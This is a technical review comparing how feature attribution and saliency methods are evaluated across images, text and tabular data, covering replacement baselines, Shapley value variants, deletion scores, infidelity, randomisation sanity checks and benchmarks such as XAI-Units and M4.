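A convolutional network needs a full rectangle of pixels, so researchers can't simply delete a region of an image. Instead, they paint it black or grey, blur it, or have another program generate pixels to match the surroundings (*inpainting*). A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so researchers can also drop the tokens for the patches they want to remove.

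Some replacements add misleading evidence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that a sharp-edged oval region on a plain background may look like a balloon to the classifier. A blurred background avoids these sharp edges. But blurring one small region removes too little, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the rest of the image.

For text, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compare five ways of removing a token:

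- replace it with the mask token
- replace its embedding with zeros
- delete it, which shortens the sentence
- stop other tokens from attending to it, as transformers do with padding
- have a language model suggest words for the gap, and average the predictions over them

A removed table column usually needs a replacement value too. Common choices are the column's average, values drawn from all the rows, and values drawn only from rows similar to the one being explained. The average may be a value that no row contains, such as 0.3 for a yes-or-no column.

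As with gradient times input, some features must get a score of zero, here because replacing them changes nothing. This happens to black pixels if the replacement is black, and to an exactly average income if the replacement is the column's average. No word in an ordinary review is identical to the mask token, so masking doesn't force any word's score to be zero.

### Inputs unlike the training data

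In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs and classified them with ResNet-50. The predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, so the network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most predictions were unrelated to the photograph. When patches were removed from a small Vision Transformer's input by dropping their tokens, the model usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

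This *missingness bias* also affects LIME, which works by removing regions of the image. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the regions agreed little more than those from random explanations would. For the transformer, they always agreed, but only because dropping a token involves no colour.

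A more informative test removed the regions that each explanation ranked highest. On ResNet-50, the predictions changed at about the same rate whether the explanations came from the network itself, from other networks or at random. On the transformer, they changed fastest when the regions were chosen using its own explanations. So the test distinguished good explanations from random ones only when the removal itself did little damage.

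Hase and colleagues measured the equivalent problem in text. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, using each of the five methods on the same tokens, and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they masked tokens or blocked attention to them. In the worst cases, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by 10 points more than the mask token did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 5 points more than blocking attention did.

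Replacing words with ones generated by a language model produces the most natural sentences, but its accuracy was often more than 10 points below that of the best method. Accuracy may be an unfair measure, because a generated word can be real evidence for the wrong class. Still, the result suggests that a realistic replacement may not be neutral.

Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs are a problem because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. The training examples never included that token, so the model's output for it depends largely on its starting parameters and the random seed. Hase and colleagues are less convinced by the common objection that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information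 was missing or because the input was strange. For a single trained model, they say, the replacement plainly caused the change.

Their solution is to add a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on incomplete inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. It seems the most thorough remedy, but it requires training a new model, so it can't help someone who needs to explain an existing one.

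Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, used one measure for all three modalities. Let p(c) be the share of complete inputs that a model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share after random removal:

missingness bias = the sum over classes c of q(c) × ln(q(c)/p(c))

If a model labels half of all brain scans "healthy" but 90% of them after random patches turn black, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Some of that shift could be correct, because a scan should look healthy if the patches cover its tumour. But Sridhar and colleagues also show a Vision Transformer switching from "tumour" to "healthy" when the patches covered only irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible.

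In the tests, black patches replaced parts of medical images, a placeholder word replaced words in medical questions, and column averages replaced values in medical tables. The model for the tables was XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree program with built-in support for missing values. Using that support instead of averages made the bias worse on two of the three tables.

Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias in all three modalities by fitting a linear correction to the model's output scores, without retraining the model. The correction learns to make predictions for incomplete inputs match those for complete ones, so it may also hide some real effects of removing features.

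### Two identical columns

Suppose a model outputs the value of column 1 and ignores column 2. In the data, column 2 is an exact copy of column 1. Both have an average of 0, and both equal 2 in the row to explain. Shapley values require the expected output when only some columns are known:

| Known columns | Other values drawn from all rows | Other values drawn from matching rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
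| Column 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Column 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The difference arises when only column 2 is known. Column 1 averages 0 across all rows, but it is always 2 in rows where column 2 equals 2.

Drawing from all rows gives *independent* Shapley values of (2, 0), because column 1 adds 2 whether it joins first or second, and column 2 adds nothing. Drawing from matching rows gives *conditional* Shapley values of (1, 1), because whichever column joins first adds 2 and the other adds 0.

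The answer (2, 0) describes what would happen to the output if someone changed the number in one cell, while (1, 1) describes how much each column's value tells us about the output.

Lundberg and Lee defined their Shapley values using conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP approximates these by drawing the unknown values independently of the known ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. They distinguish a property of a person or object from the number that a program feeds into the model. Changing one input number leaves the others unchanged, however strongly the properties are related in the world.

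*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) takes the opposite view, that the expected output should be the best estimate of the prediction when only some of the columns are known. Drawing the missing columns independently ignores how they depend on the known ones, so the paper develops better estimates of the conditional values.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that conditional values give credit to columns that a model never uses. Their linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten columns, but the conditional values of the other seven were not zero. Also, if a row shares no values with any other row, knowing any one column identifies it, so all columns get equal credit whatever the model does. Counting similar rows as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend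 on how similar the rows must be.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer taking the unknown values from one chosen reference row. In the example, the reference row (0, 0) gives the two features credits of (2, 0), and (1, 1) gives them (1, 0). The row can be chosen to limit an explanation to things a person could change. If a rejected loan applicant is compared with a reference row of the same age, age gets no credit.

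Independent draws, however, create impossible rows, such as one where the two copies are 2 and −1. A second model that outputs 6 times column 1 minus 5 times column 2 agrees with the original model on every real row, because the columns are always equal. Its conditional values are also (1, 1), but its independent values are (12, −10). Independent values can therefore depend on how a model behaves on rows that never occur in real data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious drawbacks, since conditional values require a model of how the columns are related and independent values rely on unfamiliar inputs.

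Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's columns to the average one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking. This test favours independent values by design, because it changes one column without changing the others. But a rejected applicant may well want to know how such a change would affect the prediction.

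In their second case, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The conditional ranking found more of those genes, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group. Giving credit to genes the model doesn't use is therefore helpful when the goal is to find genes to study.

Crediting a column the model never used can help or mislead someone checking the model for bias. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the conditional values still gave that column credit because it correlates with columns the model did use. They see this as a way to detect indirect reliance on a sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature itself. Reporting both versions would distinguish indirect reliance from direct use.

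*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version that accounts for which columns cause which. If column 2 is a copy of column 1, changing column 2 does not change column 1, and the answer is (2, 0). If column 1 is the copy, changing column 2 also changes column 1, and the answer is (1, 1). The term "interventional" is confusing because Chen, Janizek and colleagues use it for independent draws, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for draws that follow the causal structure. It is therefore sensible for papers to state which version they compute, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends.

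The same choice exists for images and text under other names. Replacing pixels with black or words with mask tokens is like using a single reference row, while filling them in with an inpainting model or a language model is like using conditional draws. Inpainting one patch of a lawn restores the grass, so the output barely changes even if the model relies on grass. Blacking out the patch removes the grass but adds a black square.

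### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often test an attribution method by removing features in order and following the output. Let f be the model's output, L the number of features, and x₍ₖ₎ the input without its k highest-ranked features. The *deletion score* is the average height of the resulting curve:

deletion = [f(x₍₀₎) + f(x₍₁₎) + … + f(x₍L₎)] / (L + 1)

A low *deletion score* is good because removing the important features should lower the output quickly. The *insertion score* starts from the baseline input and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a high score is good. The *area between removal curves* is the average gap between the curve for removing the lowest-ranked features first and the curve for removing the highest-ranked first.

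The table shows made-up outputs for an image with four patches. The model and the ranking of the patches stay the same throughout.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens dropped, highest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Tokens dropped, lowest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| Patches blackened, highest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
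| Patches blackened, lowest-ranked first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

Restoring the highest-ranked patches first produces the same images as removing the lowest-ranked first, in reverse order. The insertion score with dropped tokens is therefore 0.66, and the area between the curves is 0.66 − 0.40 = 0.26. With black patches, the same explanation looks better on deletion, where the score falls from 0.40 to 0.30, but worse on insertion, where it falls from 0.66 to 0.40, and the area shrinks to 0.10.

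Deletion and insertion scores may not use the same replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, which raised the insertion scores of every method they tested. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black one. This is a reason to trust the early part of a deletion curve, but the curve still ends at the black image. The paper also found that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, so the size of the units can affect which method scores best.

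Inpainting has problems too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) inpainted the removed pixels and found that Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop in output, but the drop then stalled. The review suggests that the early removals had created *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make errors.

The area between the curves at least corrects for damage that any removal would cause. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) measured the average fall in ResNet-50's output when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first. The fall was 0.60 for a random ranking and 0.71 for Integrated Gradients. On the area between the curves, the random ranking scored 0.008 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.377.

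Text researchers more often use *comprehensiveness*, the fall in output after removing the top-ranked tokens, and *sufficiency*, the fall when only those tokens remain. Hase and colleagues average comprehensiveness over removing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, whereas a deletion curve for an image continues until the whole image has been removed. The results also depend on whether the model was trained on incomplete inputs. On a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52 points for ordinary BERT models and 36 for those trained with tokens missing.

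### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues' *infidelity* checks the size of attributions as well as their order. Let I be a random change to the input x, and let φ contain one attribution per feature, expressed per unit of change:

infidelity = the average over I of [I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The term I · φ is the change in output that the attributions predict, f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change, and a perfect score is zero.

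In the example of the two identical columns, dividing the attributions by the distance from the average, 2, gives φ = (1, 0) for independent values and (0.5, 0.5) for conditional ones. Suppose the test sets one column, chosen at random, to 0:

| Change | Actual fall in output | Predicted by (1, 0) | Predicted by (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 1 becomes 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Column 2 becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

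The independent values have an infidelity of 0, and the conditional values have one of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. But if the test changes both columns together, as in any real row, both sets of values predict a fall of 2 and have an infidelity of 0.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible explanation depends on how the test changes the input. It is the gradient if the test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, leave-one-out if the test sets one feature at a time to zero, and the Shapley value with a baseline of zero if the test sets subsets of features to zero using KernelSHAP's weights. A method can therefore score best simply because it removes features the same way the test does.

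Infidelity also depends on the output's scale. Multiplying a model's output and its attributions by 10 multiplies infidelity by 100, so a score for a house price in euros can't be compared with one for a class probability. Some related measures in a catalogue by the German research centre DFKI avoid this by using the correlation between predicted and actual changes. But because correlation doesn't depend on scale, attributions that are all exactly double their correct values would still get a perfect score.

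## Does a saliency method that fails a test on images also fail it on text and tables?

Deletion scores and infidelity test a saliency method by changing the model's input. A *randomisation test* keeps the input the same and instead replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers. If the saliency map stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned.

### Randomisation tests on photographs

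*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for saliency methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the map after each step. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

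The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but *guided backpropagation* failed. It computes a gradient and sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, which produces crisp maps. These maps hardly changed even when every weight in Inception v3, a convolutional network for photographs, was replaced with a random value. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

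Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the maps. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but if they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method can fail the test because of the task chosen. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a random network's map and a trained network's map may both highlight it, and both could be right. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.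 Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, but they knew which object the trained network's map should highlight.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the network's structure can also cause a saliency method to fail the test. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Residual connections can also carry information past a random layer. In ResNet-34, which has these connections, the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores after a layer was randomised, so a faithful map should have stayed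 similar too.

Noise is a further problem with the randomisation test, because two maps of pure noise are unrelated and would pass easily. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image instead, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, even though it fails the randomisation test. Several forms of relevance propagation also did much better than those three methods.

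*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong when the network is only partly randomised, because its lower layers are still intact. That objection doesn't apply once all the weights are random, though Adebayo and colleagues showed that a single random convolutional layer is enough to make some maps trace edges.

### Integrated Gradients on photographs and film reviews

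Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the test on Inception and on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews. They compared the usual form of Integrated Gradients with a version that leaves out the *input multiplier*, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) that multiplies the average gradient.

On photographs, the usual maps kept the structure of the picture throughout. The maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step on and were about half as structurally similar to the original. On sentences, both versions changed as soon as the classifier on top of BERT was randomized.

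To see what the multiplier does, suppose an image has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The trained network's gradients are (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, −0.6) and the random network's are (−0.1, 0.9, −0.6, 0.8). Multiplying them by the pixel values gives (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8). Both maps are now blank on the left and strong on the right, simply because the pixels are 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two networks' maps, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated ones.

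| | Signs kept | Signs ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients alone | −0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradients times pixel values | −0.96 | 0.96 |

The signs here are opposite by chance. Over many random networks they would agree about half the time, so the signed similarity would average roughly 0, while the similarity without signs would stay high.

In BERT, each token has 768 such products, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues added them up. Embedding dimensions form no outline that could show up in the products, and the positive and negative products largely cancel. If the random network's gradients are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation s|x|, where |x| is the length of the token's embedding measured from the baseline. Every new set of random weights therefore reorders the tokens.

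Merging by the L2 norm would give a different result. With hundreds of dimensions, the norm of the products is usually close to s|x|, so every random network would rank the tokens in roughly the same order, from longest embedding to shortest. Real gradients aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that the text scores lost the input's pattern because the researcher chose to sum the products.

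### Was it the modality or the measure?

Kokhlikyan and colleagues judged the photographs by structural similarity and the sentences by cosine similarity. Structural similarity compares matching patches of two maps, A and B:

similarity = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are 0 throughout a patch, the result is 1. With a black baseline, the multiplier makes both maps nearly blank wherever the photograph is dark, and each such patch counts as near-perfect agreement, whereas areas that are blank in both maps do not raise cosine similarity.

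The paper also reports rank correlations. For photographs, the correlation dropped to about zero after the first step, with or without the multiplier. For sentences, the median correlation was also near zero, with more variation. Integrated Gradients passes on both by that measure. The experiments are also small, averaging over only ten inputs per modality.

Infidelity, the average squared gap between predicted and actual output changes, also can't show whether a method that fails on images will fail on text. For the intact models it was 2.84 on photographs and about 10⁻¹⁶ on sentences, but this difference doesn't mean the text explanations are better. For the usual form of Integrated Gradients, Kokhlikyan and colleagues moved the input all the way to the baseline. Completeness guarantees zero infidelity for that change if the integral is exact, so the scores measure only the error in approximating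 the integral, which depends on the scale of the model's output.

Infidelity on images also changes oddly. Randomising the last layer of Inception lowered it from 2.84 to 0.06, and randomising the next block raised it to 1,234. The paper reports an infidelity of 0.747 for one example sentence. If that sentence had been among the ten, with the same settings, their average would have been at least 0.07.

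### Later repeats on text and on a table

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, got nearly the opposite result on text. They used four BERT-like models and four datasets, combined each token's scores with the L2 norm, and randomised only the classifier on top of the pretrained layers. They measured the overlap between the top quarters of tokens as the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either set. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

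| Method | Trained and untrained classifier | Two trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 69% | 68% |
| SmoothGrad | 64% | 67% |
| Integrated Gradients | 50% | 56% |
| KernelSHAP | 29% | 65% |

The gradient methods barely distinguish a trained classifier from a random one, while KernelSHAP clearly does. Kokhlikyan and colleagues' maps had already changed completely at the same stage, with only the classifier randomised, so the amount of randomisation can't explain the disagreement. The multiplier can't fully explain it either, because the plain gradient has none. Possibly the intact layers roughly preserve the size of each token's gradient while the random classifier scrambles the signs. Taking the norm would hide the sign changes that a signed sum would show.

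Results on text also depend on which units are scored and how words are removed. In *More Than Words* (2021), using SHAP to score whole sentences instead of tokens reduced the typical overlap between trained and untrained models in 10 of 12 cases. *Double Trouble* (2021) compared two ways of removing a word. Randomising the classifier changed the sign of 71% of the scores for film-review sentences when the method deleted the word, and 62% when a language model filled the gap. Attention-based scores in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) overlapped by only 12% to 28% between trained and untrained models, and the low end of that range is close to chance.

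For tables, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) used a network that predicts white wine quality from 11 measurements. After the entire network was randomised, the scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still had a correlation of about 0.5 with the original scores. For methods that remove features, including Shapley values and LIME, the correlation fell to nearly zero. The pattern was similar on handwritten digits and photographs.

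The result on the table matched the results on images, although it comes from only one small dataset. This fits Kokhlikyan and colleagues' mechanism, since a numerical column has no embedding dimensions to sum over, so no values cancel out.

In these results, Integrated Gradients sometimes passes and sometimes fails on both images and text, depending on how the researcher merges the scores and whether the comparison keeps their signs. The results therefore don't support a rule that it fails on images and passes on text.

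### A watermark in photographs

A randomisation test can show that a saliency map does not depend on the model, but it cannot show that the map is correct. To check whether a map is correct, researchers build the data or the model so that they know which features matter.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained three groups of convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. In the first group's training photographs, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats were partly covered by a translucent watermark, so it helped distinguish the two animals. In the second group's, the watermark appeared on half of each, and the third group's had none. The first group's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test photographs where the watermark was equally common on both animals, which shows that these networks relied on it.

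The maps hardly reflected this. Clark and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, the related method Gradient SHAP, two forms of relevance propagation, and *deconvolution*, on which guided backpropagation builds. In all three groups, all five methods gave the watermark's area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been a clue or a distraction in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge detector gave similar results.

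Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but Gradient SHAP and one form of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for the two groups of networks trained with watermarks. These scores evidently depended on the number that encodes each pixel, as one would expect when a method multiplies by the input.

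A second study made whole photographs of animals and vehicles darker or brighter. Deconvolution did best there, because it responded to the change only in networks for which brightness had been a clue. The other four methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, whatever the network had learned.

A faithful map should highlight the watermark if the network uses it, and a network that has seen it on both animals may use it to work out what lies underneath. The comparison between the first two groups is stronger evidence, because one group demonstrably used the watermark as a clue and the maps barely differed. But the study covers only one type of network, ignores the signs of the scores and leaves out the plain gradient, which passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

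Part of the finding might also apply to tables, where the multiplier also gives more weight to values far from the baseline, but tables and sentences have no equivalent of edges.

### Inserted words in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up tokens in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest case, one token indicated label 0 and another indicated label 1. In harder cases, the label depended on whether a second token was present or on the order of two tokens. They added these examples to the ordinary training data, making it 20% larger.

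They also checked that the models had learned the shortcut. Models trained with the planted examples scored almost 100% on a test set where only the shortcut gave the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, as a range over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. LSTM is an older, recurrent type of network.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
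|---|---|---|
| Gradient, merged by L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, merged by mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, the best method becomes one of the worst if the researcher averages the derivatives instead of taking their norm. Integrated Gradients scored even lower than the table shows, as low as 0.10, when the baseline was BERT's padding token.

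Different choices did well on the randomisation tests. The norm of the gradient finds planted words almost perfectly in BERT, yet in Zafar and colleagues' experiment it barely distinguished trained classifiers from untrained ones. These results may be compatible, because a method can find a single decisive token and still give similar rankings for trained and untrained models when no token is decisive. But even within text, passing one test is a poor guide to whether a method will pass the other.

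The ranking for BERT doesn't hold for the LSTM, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for images. For numerical columns, the choice between a norm and a mean doesn't arise.

### Known functions in tables

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built tests with planted answers for tables, images and text in *XAI-Units*. For tables, they set the weights of small networks by hand, so they knew what each column contributed. For images, they trained networks to recognise shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. For text, they trained a small Llama language model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt.

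| Test | Score | Integrated Gradients | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table: weighted sum of columns | Squared error (0 is best) | 0.000 | Several tied at 0.000 |
| Table: one column cancels another | Squared error | 0.175 | Shapley sampling, 0.055 |
| Image: convolutional network | Share inside the object (1 is best) | 0.949 | Gradient times input, 0.955 |
| Image: Vision Transformer | Share inside the object | 0.675 | Gradient times input and DeepLIFT, 0.708 |
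| Text: trigger word | Share on the trigger (1 is best) | 0.040 | Deleting each token, 1.000 |

The worst method also varies. KernelSHAP had the largest error when columns cancelled each other out (0.470). Gradient times input was worst when a value of 0 was itself meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0, because multiplying by 0 gives that column no credit. Integrated Gradients was worst on text.

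We can't conclude from these results that Integrated Gradients works on tables and images but not on text. A squared error can't be converted into a share, and Integrated Gradients is the only method that appears in both the image and the text tests. The text test also used a blank space as its baseline, and Bastings and colleagues got up to 0.99 from the same method with a mask token. Deletion suits a model that responds to a single word.

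OpenXAI, an earlier benchmark for tables, generates rows in clusters and works out the correct attributions for the most accurate possible model. Lee and colleagues point out that a trained model may be less accurate, in which case those attributions may not necessarily be correct for the trained model.

### Do planted answers represent natural data?

A perfectly accurate model may ignore some of the relevant features that a researcher planted in the data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A saliency map that left out the centre would have been faithful to the network, but it would have scored lower against the full set of planted objects.

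Their remedy is to set the weights of an image network by hand. Its task is to find the most common colour among several patches, and it recognises a colour (R, G, B) with

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I is 1 if that part of the pixel's colour matches and 0 otherwise. Three matches give 1, and anything less gives 0. The network then counts the pixels of each colour, so every pixel in a patch matters equally. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, nevertheless gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to others of similar colour right beside them.

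That is a clear error, but networks built by hand may behave differently from trained ones. When columns cancelled each other out, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on Lee and colleagues' hand-built network and 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients drop to zero.

Planted features can also be too easy to find. Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in medical images often stand out from their surroundings, so a method that just follows contrast would look accurate. Bastings and colleagues' planted tokens don't occur in ordinary text, but a real shortcut may consist of common words, such as "3 out of 10" in a film review. To reduce this problem, they also scattered single planted tokens through ordinary examples without changing the label. They recommend the gradient norm only for BERT,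 and only for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could determine the label.

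## What do benchmarks that cover several modalities find?

XAI-Units scored its planted-answer tests with a squared error for tables and a share for images and text, so the scores can't be used to tell whether a method works better in one modality than in another. Other benchmarks try to avoid this problem by using the same measures for every modality.

### M4: photographs and film reviews

Li and colleagues' M4 (2023) is an early and detailed benchmark of saliency methods for image and text models. It uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five per class, and a set of film reviews. Nine image networks, including three sizes of ResNet and three of Vision Transformer, classify the photographs, and five text transformers label the reviews positive or negative. The saliency methods are Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME, Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention, and two versions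 of Bidirectional Explanations, a method for transformers. M4 includes no tabular data, which Li and colleagues leave to future work, and no probes.

Every explanation gets up to five scores:

- the average fall in output when the highest-ranked features go first
- the area between the removal curves
- infidelity
- agreement, the cosine similarity between the map for one model and the average of the same method's maps for all the models
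- recovery of patches painted on the photographs as planted answers

Agreement is the least convincing of these measures because it uses the consensus of several models in place of the correct explanation. A method that traced the edges of a photograph, regardless of what the network had learned, would produce the same map for all nine networks and score a perfect 1, despite having the fault that randomisation tests are designed to detect.

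For ResNet-50, Li and colleagues also scored a random ranking of the pixels. Higher is better in every column except infidelity.

| Ranking | Fall, highest-ranked first | Area between curves | Agreement | Infidelity | Planted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
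| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Grad-CAM is barely better than chance on the first measure but the best of the three on the second. Only the area between the curves corrects for the damage that removing pixels causes regardless of the order in which they are removed.

Li and colleagues correlated each pair of five measures over all combinations of model and method, and the correlations ranged from −0.59 to 0.58. The −0.59 is the closest agreement in the set, because it pairs infidelity, where low scores are good, with a measure where high scores are good. If infidelity is reversed so that high scores are good on all five measures, the correlations range from −0.17 to 0.59. Even at 0.59, one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

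### What M4's summary score leaves out

To compare methods overall, Li and colleagues combine the measures into one number per model and method:

summary = z(fall) + z(area) + z(agreement) − z(infidelity) + z(planted patches)

Here z(s) = (s − mean)/(standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the methods tried on the same model. A positive summary means a method did better than their average.

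| Model | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.54 | −0.67 | Grad-CAM, 1.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 | −0.38 | Integrated Gradients |
| ResNet-152 | 1.6 | −1.1 | Integrated Gradients |
| Vision Transformer, small | −2.7 | −2.3 | Bidirectional Explanations, 3.0 |
| Vision Transformer, base | −1.9 | −0.79 | Bidirectional Explanations, 2.6 |
| Vision Transformer, large | 0.87 | 0.28 | Bidirectional Explanations, 2.0 |
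| DistilBERT | −0.69 | −5.1 | Bidirectional Explanations, 2.8 |
| BERT, base | 2.0 | −5.6 | Integrated Gradients |
| BERT, large | 0.49 | −4.1 | LIME, 3.5 |

No method is consistently best, and the best one changes even between sizes of the same network. The modalities differ most clearly on SmoothGrad, which ranks last on all five text models but first on MobileNet, one of the image networks. Li and colleagues suspect that the amount of noise to add to embeddings is hard to tune, so the poor results on text may reflect a bad setting rather than a weakness of the method.

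LIME did well on BERT, but Li and colleagues left it out of the image comparison because it scores super-pixels there, while the other methods score smaller units. They also warn that LIME has an advantage on text because it fits its scores to the effect of removing words, which two of the measures also test.

The summary can be used to compare how methods rank across modalities, but not how well they perform in absolute terms. For ResNet-50, the three areas between the curves are 0.424, 0.377 and 0.369, which standardise to 1.40, −0.54 and −0.87. If each area were 0.36 lower, SmoothGrad's would be 0.009, about the same as a random ranking's, but the standardised values would not change. So the scores of 2.0 for Integrated Gradients on BERT and 1.6 on ResNet-152 don't show that it explains BERT better.

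The scores also depend on which other methods were compared. Three methods were tested on the convolutional networks, five on the Vision Transformers and six on the text models, counting both versions of Bidirectional Explanations. A standardised value cannot exceed 1.41 with three methods or 2.24 with six.

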